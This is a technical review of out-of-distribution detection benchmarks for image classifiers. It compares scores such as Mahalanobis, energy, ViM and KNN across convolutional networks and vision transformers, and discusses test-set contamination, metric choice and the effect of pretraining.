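NINCO's creators displayed a ViT's top five predictions beside each image they checked, to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This may have made them slightly more likely to notice the objects that a ViT recognises, which would favour ViTs in later tests. They also chose NINCO's out-of-distribution classes to be varied and difficult, so a detector's error rate on NINCO doesn't estimate its error rate in ordinary use.

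### Test images that contain a training class

A test set is contaminated if some of its supposed OOD images show a training class. Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other images, an object from a training class appears incidentally, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each common test set and ignored unclear cases. The table shows the share they found contaminated and what that share implies for a detector that rejects every genuine OOD image but treats the contaminated ones like ordinary ID images.

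| Test set | Contaminated | Resulting FPR95 | Resulting AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% |

At the usual threshold, this detector accepts 95% of the contaminated images, because it accepts 95% of all ID images. On SSB-hard, that gives a false-positive rate of 0.95 × 41.6%, or 39.5%. The detector ranks each genuine OOD image as more OOD than every ID image, but it does so for a contaminated image only half the time, so the AUROC is 58.4% + 0.5 × 41.6%, or 79.2%. The SSB-hard contamination rate is uncertain by about five percentage points because it comes from a sample of 400. The Places figure applies to a 50-class subset used with ImageNet, so it doesn't measure contamination in the Places365 images in OpenOOD's CIFAR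 tests.

SSB-hard supplies half of the near-OOD average for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, so under the same assumption, even a detector that was perfect on NINCO would average only 89.6%. The highest near-OOD AUROC that Zhang and colleagues report on ImageNet-1K is 82.16%, so the room for improvement may be much smaller than the gap to 100%. The assumption is probably too strict for images in which the training-class object is small or partly hidden. A detector may reject many of these and get a higher AUROC, but only by failing to recognise objects it should have accepted.

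Contamination can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A accepts 40% of genuine OOD images and 95% of contaminated ones, while B accepts 50% and 60%. A is better on both counts, but its measured FPR95 on SSB-hard would be 62.9%, against 54.2% for B. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an image of a flying fox, a type of bat, with oranges in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and accepted the image with high confidence. A ResNet-50 predicted a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image. The benchmark counts the ViT's acceptance as an error and the ResNet-50's rejection as a success.

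Removing contaminated images from four test sets lowered a ViT's FPR95 on every set, and the drop was larger with the Mahalanobis score than with the maximum softmax probability. On Species, where 57.0% of the images were contaminated, FPR95 fell by 33.2 percentage points with Mahalanobis and 25.6 with the maximum softmax probability. On Places, it fell by 26.3 and 19.6 points, respectively.

The larger gain for Mahalanobis does not require any special property of distance scores. If a share $p$ of the images is contaminated, and a detector accepts a share $a$ of those and $f$ of the genuine OOD images, then

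$$\text{measured FPR95} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f.$$

Cleaning the set leaves $f$, an improvement of $p(a-f)$, so detectors that separate the two kinds of image better gain more. Contamination had understated the advantage of Mahalanobis on this ViT, and it could do the same to a logit score on another network.

### One average over different test sets

Even with clean images, an average depends on which test sets it includes. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) show this in *No True State-of-the-Art?* with two artificial two-dimensional datasets. In the first, the OOD points lie far from the training points and from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about ID points, so the maximum softmax probability gets an AUROC of 0%, while a nearest-neighbour distance gets 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray ID points.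 The maximum softmax probability gets 100% and the nearest-neighbour distance gets 32.5%.

Averaged over both datasets, the distance score wins by 66.3% to 50%. If a benchmark included two datasets of the second kind, the maximum softmax probability would win by 66.7% to 55%, although neither scoring method would have changed.

They found less extreme disagreements with a ResNet-34 on 16 pairs of real ID and OOD datasets. Mahalanobis beat the maximum softmax probability on 14 pairs and beat ODIN on 12. The amount of training data can also change which method wins. When they trained on only a tenth of the ID data, those counts fell to 7 and 3, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating a covariance from few images.

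Changing the test sets between OpenOOD versions had a similar effect. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, KNN leads the maximum softmax probability on near-OOD by 80.8% to 69.3% in the first version, but trails it by about five points in version 1.5. The first version's near-OOD group included ImageNet-O, which puts the maximum softmax probability at a disadvantage, and none of that group's four datasets remains in the near-OOD group of version 1.5. Differences in code or tuning may also have contributed.

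A test set with a narrow theme can also give one method an unusually large lead. When Wang and colleagues compared nine methods on BiT, the best beat the average of all nine by 5.61 points on OpenImage-O, 6.06 on iNaturalist and 10.52 on Textures. They describe narrow sets as easy to "hack", meaning a method can do well on them without being good at OOD detection in general. A large lead on textures could still be useful to someone who expects texture-like inputs, but it shouldn't dominate an overall average.

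NINCO's summary figure is the mean FPR95 over its 64 classes, weighted equally. The best combination in the study, a pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis, has a mean of 27.5%, but it accepts 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of donuts as in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing per-class results.

### Choosing AUROC or FPR95

OpenOOD's main tables use AUROC, while the main results on NINCO use FPR95. Bitterwolf and colleagues also report AUROC and say it leads to the same conclusions. That holds for many of their comparisons, but the metric makes a large difference when comparing Mahalanobis with the maximum softmax probability. Mahalanobis is better on 15 of their 26 trained classifiers by FPR95 and on 22 by AUROC.

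A SwinV2 transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K is one of the seven classifiers for which the better of the two methods depends on the metric. Mahalanobis has a worse FPR95 than the other method (62.8% against 51.1%) but a better AUROC (88.0% against 86.3%). The best method overall also depends on the metric, since ReAct, which limits large feature values before computing the energy, has the best FPR95 and ViM has the best AUROC.

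### Tuning on OOD images

If researchers try several values of $D$ for the residual score, or of $k$ for KNN, on the OOD test images and report the best result, the method looks better than it would be on unfamiliar inputs. This also disadvantages methods with nothing to tune, such as the maximum softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier papers for tuning on test data. OpenOOD provides separate validation images, which avoids the most direct form of the problem.

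The validation images can still influence the ranking, because they come from the same sources as some of the test images. The CIFAR benchmarks take them from Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD set, while the ImageNet benchmarks take them from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set. Tuning on ImageNet therefore favours settings that work on far-OOD images, and the benchmark also applies those settings to SSB-hard and NINCO. Zhang and colleagues say that the validation and test classes do not overlap, but this is hard to guarantee for OpenImage-O, which was not built from a list of classes.

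Tajwar and colleagues measured how access to OOD images changes their comparisons. ODIN beat their own distance score on 4 of the 16 pairs without this access, and on 8 after they tuned ODIN on OOD images. With a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis beat the maximum softmax probability on 7 pairs before tuning and 10 after. They did not tune $D$ or $k$, so these counts don't show how much tuning would improve the residual or KNN.

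### ViM is in the tables, but the bare residual is not

Both versions of OpenOOD and the NINCO study include ViM, but none of the three includes the residual score alone or a PCA reconstruction error of the features. The first version of OpenOOD has a category for reconstruction methods, but its example, DRÆM, reconstructs the image itself. Results for these two scores come from papers that propose or compare particular methods. Wang and colleagues report the residual score alone next to ViM, and Fang and colleagues test a PCA reconstruction error.

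Treating a ViM result as a result for the residual alone can greatly overstate how well the residual performs. On BiT, ViM's AUROC averages 90.91% over the four test sets of Wang and colleagues, nearly seven points above the residual alone. The best of the other methods reaches 86.62%, so ViM ranks first while the residual ranks below at least one older method.

ViM is the energy score plus a scaled residual, so the difference between the ViM and energy results in the benchmark tables indirectly shows what the residual adds at that scale. For the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5, adding it lowers the near-OOD AUROC by 3.8 points and raises the far-OOD AUROC by 3.2. The residual's own AUROC cannot be calculated from these figures because it depends on how the residual orders individual images, which the averages do not preserve.

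## Results on convolutional networks

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested the residual score, ViM and seven other scores on three convolutional networks. BiT is a 101-layer variant of ResNet, RepVGG is a modern version of VGG, and ResNet-50d is a lightly modified ResNet-50. All three were trained only on ImageNet-1K and classify 80–82% of its test images correctly. The table gives the average AUROC over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O.

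| Score | BiT | RepVGG | ResNet-50d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.25% | 78.10% | 77.99% |
| Energy | 78.48% | 76.38% | 71.08% |
| KL matching | 83.63% | 81.35% | 82.72% |
| Residual | 84.14% | 84.19% | 87.01% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.62% | 86.07% | 88.33% |
| ViM | 90.91% | 87.81% | 89.22% |

The residual beats energy on all three networks, by 5.7 points on BiT and 15.9 on ResNet-50d. It trails Mahalanobis by only 1.3 to 2.5 points, although it uses no class labels. On RepVGG, its FPR95 is slightly better than Mahalanobis's, at 59.00% against 59.39%.

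Energy is a weak baseline here, though. It does worse than the maximum softmax probability on RepVGG and ResNet-50d. The strongest score based only on the classifier's outputs is KL matching, which measures how far an image's class probabilities are from the closest class average. On BiT, it comes within 0.5 points of the residual score.

The averages also include ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because they fool the softmax. Without that set, the residual's lead over energy shrinks to 1.6 points on BiT, 6.5 on RepVGG and 12.2 on ResNet-50d. KL matching then beats the residual on BiT, 89.6% to 85.0%, and trails it by about a point on the other two networks. So the 2022 results support the residual over energy, but they don't show that feature-based scores beat scores based on classifier outputs in general.

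### OpenOOD's ranking

Zhang and colleagues obtained a very different ranking in OpenOOD v1.5. The results below come from ResNet-18s trained for 100 epochs with the standard classification loss, except on ImageNet-1K, which uses the pretrained ResNet-50. Their tables include two activation-shaping methods, which change the feature vector before computing a logit score. ReAct clips large feature values, and ASH removes some values and rescales the rest. Each cell gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC.

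| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
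| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |

On CIFAR-10, KNN performs best on near-OOD images and ViM performs best on far-OOD images, while ASH performs worst on both. On ImageNet-1K, ASH performs best on both. KNN and ViM perform worse than the maximum softmax probability on the near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, where Mahalanobis is close to chance.

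The ImageNet-200 results come from a ResNet-18, like those on CIFAR-10, but the ranking is closer to the one on ImageNet-1K. ASH leads on far-OOD images, and Mahalanobis is far behind on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 therefore can't be the main reason for the reversal.

Image type doesn't fully explain the differences between datasets either, because Mahalanobis also does badly on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, with a near-OOD AUROC of 58.69%. The sharpest drop is from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. More classes may make a single shared covariance a worse fit, but the test sets change too, and four datasets are not enough to identify the cause.

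Relative Mahalanobis recovers most of the loss. It adds more than 20 points of near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, but only 5.6 points on CIFAR-10. This fits Ren and colleagues' argument that the plain distance includes a lot of variation that ID and OOD images share.

On ImageNet-1K, ViM detects far-OOD images better than energy does, but near-OOD images worse. ViM also outperforms energy on far-OOD images for the other three datasets, though by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-200. Adding the residual lowers near-OOD performance by 5.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on ImageNet-200, but raises it by 1.1 on CIFAR-10.

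### Two ResNet-50s on the same three test sets

Energy does much better in OpenOOD than in the 2022 results, and Mahalanobis does much worse. The choice of test sets could explain these differences. OpenOOD's far-OOD group for ImageNet-1K consists of three of the four sets that Wang and colleagues used, so averaging their ResNet-50d results over those three gives a nearly like-for-like comparison.

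| Score | ResNet-50d, Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.28% | 85.23% |
| KL matching | 87.95% | 87.60% |
| Maximum logit | 82.39% | 89.57% |
| Energy | 76.79% | 89.47% |
| ReAct | 87.90% | 93.67% |
| Residual | 88.96% | not tested |
| Mahalanobis | 91.05% | 74.25% |
| ViM | 91.95% | 92.68% |

The maximum softmax probability and KL matching, which use only the probabilities, barely change. Energy and maximum logit, which also depend on the overall level of the logits, are 12.7 and 7.2 points higher on OpenOOD's network. Mahalanobis is 16.8 points lower on that network.

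Energy's result is 71.08% on the original four sets and 89.47% in OpenOOD, a gap of 18.4 points between the two studies. Dropping ImageNet-O accounts for 5.7 of those points. The other 12.7 must come mainly from the network and from differences in the experiments.

The two networks were probably trained quite differently. OpenOOD's ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.18%, while ResNet-50d reaches 80.52%. The "d" variant also has a slightly different architecture, so training may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

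The two papers also set ReAct's clipping limit differently. Zhang and colleagues choose it using validation images, while Wang and colleagues fix it at the 99th percentile. With that fixed limit, ReAct on RepVGG averages 49.14% across the four datasets, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

### An ordinary ResNet-50 and a contrastive one

Müller and Hein's 2025 comparison of 44 ImageNet networks is a more direct test of the effect of training because it includes two ResNet-50s trained differently. The one labelled "supcon" used supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better) averaged over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. It also includes two newer convolutional designs, EfficientNetV2-L and ConvNeXt-B. ASH-S is a variant of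 ASH.

| Score | ResNet50 | ResNet50-supcon | EfficientNetV2-L | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.0% | 54.0% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% | 74.2% | 90.9% |
| ReAct | 99.4% | 42.1% | 57.4% | 86.9% |
| ASH-S | 80.3% | 40.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| KNN | 67.8% | 47.0% | 48.9% | 58.7% |
| ViM | 53.1% | 72.0% | 48.9% | 52.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% | 41.3% | 54.2% |
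| Relative Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 90.2% | 38.0% | 50.0% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 52.0% | 44.5% | 34.6% | 44.6% |

A detector that guesses at random has an FPR95 of 95%, so energy is no better than guessing at the FPR95 threshold on the ordinary ResNet50, where Mahalanobis is the best score in the whole comparison. On the contrastive network, Mahalanobis is no better than guessing, and energy accepts fewer than half of the OOD images.

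The reversal also appears on the hand-checked NINCO images, so contaminated test images can't explain it. The FPR95 of Mahalanobis rises from 69.9% on the ordinary network to 98.3% on the contrastive one, while that of energy falls from 94.7% to 57.0%.

The residual's performance seems to change between networks in the same direction as Mahalanobis's. On the ordinary ResNet-50, adding the residual to the energy lowers FPR95 from 95.9% to 53.1%, so nearly all of ViM's success there comes from the residual. On the contrastive network, the same addition raises FPR95 from 47.3% to 72.0%. Knowing only that a classifier is a ResNet-50 is therefore not enough to predict whether the residual will help.

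Mahalanobis beats energy on ten of the eleven convolutional networks that Müller and Hein tested without ImageNet-21K pretraining, including all sizes of EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXtV2. The exception is the contrastive network. ViM and Mahalanobis are closer, with Mahalanobis ahead on eight of the eleven. Making a ResNet deeper changes little. Mahalanobis has an FPR95 of 45.9% on the 101-layer version and 44.4% on the 152-layer version, while energy stays above 80% on both.

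Normalised Mahalanobis, which scales each feature vector to length one before fitting, is the most consistent score in this group. It gives the best result of all sixteen scores on eight of the eleven networks. Its worst FPR95 is 52.0%, compared with 95.5% for the plain version, and occurs on the ordinary ResNet50, the only network on which scaling makes Mahalanobis worse.

ASH-S varies most across these networks. It is the best score on the contrastive ResNet-50 but accepts over 99% of OOD images as in-distribution on EfficientNetV2-L and ConvNeXt-B. ASH's first place on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a newer convolutional network.

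### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

Smaller changes in training can also favour one score over another. Zhang and colleagues tried several kinds of data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied. AugMix, which mixes differently altered copies of an image, raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by 4.0 points for ASH and 1.5 for the maximum softmax probability. RegMixup, which adds blends of two images to the training data, raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 by 0.8 points for the maximum softmax probability but lowered it by 3.0 for ASH.

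Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran a much larger version of this experiment. They collected 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The recipes include many kinds of augmentation, contrastive and self-supervised learning, long modern training schedules, and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. They tested every network with 21 detectors on eight OOD test sets. The detectors include Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM, but not the residual alone.

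The eight test sets include OpenOOD's near and far groups for ImageNet, plus two sets of simple greyscale images (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and a set of synthetic images. An average over all of them therefore gives more weight to very unusual images than OpenOOD does.

No detector was best for every recipe. Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE, another activation-shaping method, had the best average rank, 5.15. GRAM, which compares statistics of the features from many layers with those of the training images, came second at 6.54. The 95% confidence intervals for SCALE and GRAM overlap, so their order is uncertain.

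GRAM's high rank is surprising because it is one of the weakest methods in OpenOOD's own ImageNet-1K results, scoring 61.70% on near-OOD and 79.71% on far-OOD images. In the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues explain that they used a different implementation, which follows the original method and includes the intermediate layers, so the two benchmarks tested different versions of GRAM under the same name. The extra test sets may also have raised its rank.

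SCALE, ASH and ReAct perform at or near their best on the baseline network, which was trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe and has an accuracy of 76.19%. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these methods were developed on similar networks. OpenOOD's ResNet-50 has almost exactly the same accuracy, which would explain why activation-shaping methods top its ImageNet-1K table.

### Better accuracy, worse detection

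Three training recipes show how improving classification can hurt detection. MixUp blends pairs of training images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. TorchVision 2 combines both with other techniques. The table, based on the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, gives each network's accuracy and its AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets. The last two columns give FPR95 with iNaturalist as the OOD set.

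| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Maximum logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19% | 89.07% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

Krumpl and colleagues ran the detectors in OpenOOD's framework. If they kept its convention for FPR95, which treats OOD as the positive group, these values can't be compared with Müller and Hein's, but the trend is clear either way. These recipes make the features smaller and more tightly packed, so ReAct has less to clip.

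Müller and Hein's ordinary ResNet50 has 80.9% accuracy, the same as TorchVision 2, and ReAct fails on both in the same way. The two studies may well have used the same weights. If so, the energy score performs near chance on Müller and Hein's network because of the network's modern training recipe.

Krumpl and colleagues describe an overall pattern in which detection first improves and then worsens as accuracy increases. Up to the baseline's accuracy, more accurate networks tend to have higher AUROC (rank correlation 0.38). Most of the networks at the low end of accuracy had adversarial training. The least accurate of them classifies 54.55% of images correctly and has a mean AUROC of 70.62%.

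The evidence for the fall is weaker. Among networks at least as accurate as the baseline, accuracy barely predicts the ranking by mean AUROC (rank correlation −0.082). AugMix has the highest mean AUROC, 89.72%, and is also 1.4 points more accurate than the baseline. Two closely related recipes, A1 and A1h, have accuracies of 80.14% and 80.15%, but their mean AUROCs are 84.65% and 75.69%. Some modern recipes clearly harm detection, but high accuracy does not distinguish them from AugMix.

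Part of the rise comes from how the scores treat misclassified ID images. A score such as the maximum softmax probability is low when the classifier is unsure, so it tends to separate misclassified ID images poorly from OOD images. Across the 56 networks, the maximum softmax probability separates OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.70%. For KNN, the figures are 89.13% and 83.96%. A network's AUROC is the average of these two values, weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect predictions. If both values stayed fixed, a 20-point drop in accuracy would lower the AUROC by 4.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and by only 1.0 for KNN.

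This can't be the whole explanation, because the two values change. Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall in correctly classified images alone and in misclassified images alone.

### How much depends on the pairing

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The kind of OOD image accounts for 34.2%, the network for 9.7% and the detector for 7.1%. The pairing of network and detector accounts for another 21.1%, beyond the average performance of each. Choosing a detector that suits the network therefore matters more than choosing one that performs well on average.

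Some of this share could be noise, because 56 networks and 21 detectors make so many pairings. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports an F-statistic of 8.47, which implies that noise alone would produce a share of about 2.5%, so most of the pairing effect is real. The effect's share rose to about a third of the variation when Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle.

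A network may also have a poor average across detectors only because many of them are unsuitable for it. The supervised contrastive network in this study has a mean AUROC of 79.02%, ten points below the baseline. But Müller and Hein tested a supervised contrastive ResNet-50 with slightly higher accuracy, and its best detector has an FPR95 of 40.6%, compared with 49.5% for the best detector on their ordinary ResNet-50.

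For a network with standard training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend the top methods from existing benchmarks. For a network trained with a modern recipe or strong regularisation, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis, because these are usually more stable. The results of Müller and Hein only partly support this advice. On their ordinary ResNet50, KNN and relative Mahalanobis beat energy and ReAct, but plain Mahalanobis beats both. On the contrastive network, relative Mahalanobis accepts 90.2% of OOD images, compared with 54.0% for the maximum softmax probability. As a safer alternative, Krumpl and colleagues suggest comparing several detectors on the network that will be used.

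## Results on vision transformers and the effect of pretraining

The pairing of network and score matters for transformers too. Wang and colleagues tested three transformers in 2022. ViT-B/16 has the standard design. In Swin, patches exchange information mostly within windows of neighbouring patches. DeiT is a ViT trained with a recipe that doesn't need a larger pretraining dataset. The table gives average AUROC, then average FPR95, over the same four OOD sets as for the convolutional networks.

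| Score | ViT-B/16 | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.40 / 41.65 | 87.57 / 43.44 | 79.48 / 66.43 |
| Energy | 94.90 / 22.43 | 87.77 / 35.08 | 72.80 / 70.14 |
| KL matching | 90.89 / 35.77 | 88.87 / 46.99 | 83.49 / 64.80 |
| Residual | 92.93 / 30.23 | 92.88 / 37.38 | 84.15 / 74.13 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.02 / 19.45 | 92.16 / 40.39 | 85.03 / 73.18 |
| ViM | 96.23 / 18.07 | 94.11 / 31.04 | 85.25 / 69.95 |

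On the ViT, the residual has a lower AUROC than energy on all four test sets, with the largest gap, 4.4 points, on OpenImage-O. On Swin, the residual has a higher AUROC than both energy and Mahalanobis on all four. Energy has a better average FPR95 on Swin, but only because of ImageNet-O, where it accepts 45.70% of the OOD images and the residual accepts 68.55%. Averaged over the other three sets, FPR95 is 27.0% for the residual and 31.5% for energy.

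The rankings by AUROC and FPR95 differ most on DeiT. The residual has the third-best AUROC of the nine scores that Wang and colleagues tested, but the worst FPR95. This could happen if slightly more than 5% of the ID images had very large residuals, which would raise the threshold. Mahalanobis has the same problem, with the second-best AUROC and the second-worst FPR95.

These results don't support a single rule for transformers. The residual performs worse than energy on the ViT, and better on DeiT by AUROC but not by FPR95. On Swin, the FPR95 result depends on one test set.

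### DeiT behaves like a convolutional network

Of the six networks Wang and colleagues tested, ViT and Swin had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet-21K. DeiT and the three convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

DeiT is a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, so it helps separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. Its results are much closer to those of the convolutional networks. With the maximum softmax probability, the four networks trained only on ImageNet-1K have average AUROCs between 77.25% and 79.48%, while Swin and the ViT reach 87.57% and 89.40%. With ViM, the four range from 85.25% to 90.91%, and DeiT is the lowest. The energy score is weak on DeiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50d. Wang and colleagues credit pretraining on ImageNet-21K for the better overall results of the ViT and Swin.

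The residual does have a lower AUROC on Textures with transformers than with convolutional networks. It is between 93.05% and 97.66% on the three convolutional networks, but 92.21% on the ViT, 91.31% on Swin and 82.68% on DeiT. Pretraining doesn't remove this weakness, although it may reduce it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ViT does worse because it responds strongly to local patches. A texture can contain patches that look like parts of an ImageNet object without showing the whole object. They did not test this explanation directly, and three networks of each kind are too few to confirm it.

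### The same architectures with and without ImageNet-21K

The 44 networks that Müller and Hein compared in 2025 allow a better test, because ten architectures appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Four are sizes or versions of the convolutional ConvNeXt, and six are transformers. The table shows one or two examples of each type. Each cell gives the score for the network trained only on ImageNet-1K, followed by the score for the pretrained version. Scores are FPR95 averages over the five OpenOOD test sets for ImageNet-1K.

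| Network | Accuracy | Energy | KNN | ViM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 → 86.3% | 90.9 → 40.1% | 58.7 → 37.2% | 52.8 → 29.5% | 54.2 → 33.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 85.5 → 87.6% | 70.8 → 27.2% | 53.4 → 31.2% | 46.8 → 22.4% | 46.3 → 25.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6 → 87.1% | 66.2 → 35.5% | 55.0 → 40.0% | 49.9 → 35.7% | 47.9 → 41.6% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 85.1 → 86.7% | 82.3 → 54.7% | 66.1 → 40.2% | 44.7 → 41.1% | 51.5 → 39.8% |
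| ViT-B16-augreg | 79.2 → 84.5% | 59.6 → 33.7% | 65.5 → 54.3% | 63.4 → 26.9% | 49.6 → 25.7% |

Pretraining improves every score in the table, on both convolutional networks and transformers. With the Mahalanobis score, ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXtV2-B each gain about 21 points, more than SwinV2-B or DeiT3-B16. Pretraining therefore probably accounts for much of the apparent advantage of transformers in the 2022 results.

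Averaged over all ten architectures, pretraining lowers FPR95 most for energy (30.4 points), followed by KNN (19.9), ViM (18.5) and Mahalanobis (14.6). This shrinks Mahalanobis's average lead over energy from 20.4 points to 4.5. On the NINCO images alone, Mahalanobis beats energy on all ten networks without pretraining, but on only five with it. Mahalanobis has its lowest error rates on pretrained networks, but pretraining makes the choice between Mahalanobis and energy less clear.

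Pretraining changes the residual's contribution differently even between transformers. Without pretraining, adding the residual to the energy, as ViM does, lowers SwinV2-B's FPR95 by 16.3 points. With pretraining, it barely changes the average FPR95, because improvements on Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O offset worse results on SSB-hard and NINCO. For the augreg ViT, adding the residual instead raises FPR95 by 3.8 points without pretraining and lowers it by 6.8 points with pretraining.

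Higher accuracy doesn't explain the benefit of pretraining. The smallest ConvNeXtV2 with ImageNet-21K pretraining classifies 85.1% of ImageNet images correctly, one percentage point less than the largest ConvNeXtV2 without it. Yet the smaller model has a lower FPR95 with every score in the table. For example, its FPR95 is 32.5% with Mahalanobis and 37.3% with energy, compared with 41.7% and 68.0% for the larger model.

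Another possible explanation is that the pretrained networks have already learned some of the OOD classes. SSB-hard consists entirely of ImageNet-21K classes, so if this were the main benefit, pretraining should help much more there than on NINCO. But with the energy score, pretraining lowers FPR95 by about 37 points on SSB-hard and 44 on NINCO for ConvNeXtV2-B, and by about 35 and 34 points for SwinV2-B. This comparison is imperfect because ImageNet-21K may also include some of NINCO's classes, and because many SSB-hard images contain an ImageNet-1K class, which leaves less room for improvement on that dataset.

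Developers may also have fine-tuned the two versions of an architecture differently, so the table doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the data. Pretraining doesn't always help small DeiT3 models. For DeiT3-S16, it improves Mahalanobis by only 2.2 points and makes ViM 4.3 points worse.

### Is there still a transformer advantage?

Good feature-based detection on ImageNet does not require a transformer. Among base-size networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ConvNeXtV2-B has an FPR95 of 25.0% with Mahalanobis, slightly better than the augreg ViT (25.7%) and far better than SwinV2-B or DeiT3-B16. The large pretrained ConvNeXtV2, also a convolutional network, has the lowest FPR95 on NINCO in the comparison, 18.4% with normalised Mahalanobis. The best transformer, a large EVA02 model, has 18.6%.

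The architecture can still matter. MLP-Mixer combines information from different patches with fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention. The base-size version was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but its FPR95 is 63.3% with Mahalanobis and 83.0% with energy. Its accuracy is also low, at 76.6%, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the high FPR95.

Müller and Hein's CIFAR-100 results are less favourable to ConvNeXt. They compared ImageNet-pretrained networks with ResNets on the six OpenOOD test sets for CIFAR-100. The table again gives average FPR95.

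| Network | Maximum logit | KNN | ViM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S16, ImageNet-21K | 37.63% | 31.91% | 24.90% | 25.51% |
| SwinV2-S, ImageNet-1K | 40.96% | 36.27% | 34.02% | 40.10% |
| DeiT3-S, ImageNet-21K | 42.37% | 36.81% | 39.99% | 41.99% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet-21K | 57.44% | 51.16% | 51.18% | 52.48% |
| ResNet-18 | 79.87% | 76.61% | 79.61% | 79.48% |

ConvNeXt-T performs worse than all three transformers with every score, even though SwinV2-S was pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. Architecture could explain this, but the comparison includes only one ConvNeXt, and its fine-tuning may have suited CIFAR-100 less well. The gap between ConvNeXt-T and the ResNet-18 is about as large as the gap between ConvNeXt-T and the ViT.

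On the easier CIFAR-10 benchmark, the scores perform almost equally well with a pretrained ViT-B/16. Energy reaches an AUROC of 99.42%, Mahalanobis 99.60%, KNN 99.64% and ViM 99.67%. Most of the differences between scores seen on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 almost disappear with such a network.

### Five ViT-B/16 networks

Two networks with the same architecture and a similar amount of pretraining can suit different scores. The 2025 comparison includes five ViT-B/16s with large-scale pretraining. "Augreg" means a tuned combination of augmentation and regularisation, which discourages overfitting. "Orig" and "miil" are other training recipes on ImageNet-21K. The last network was first trained with CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Its label indicates further training on about 12,000 ImageNet classes before the final 1,000. All results are FPR95 values.

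| ViT-B/16 version | Accuracy | Energy | KNN | ViM | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5% | 33.7% | 54.3% | 26.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| orig | 81.8% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 29.0% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
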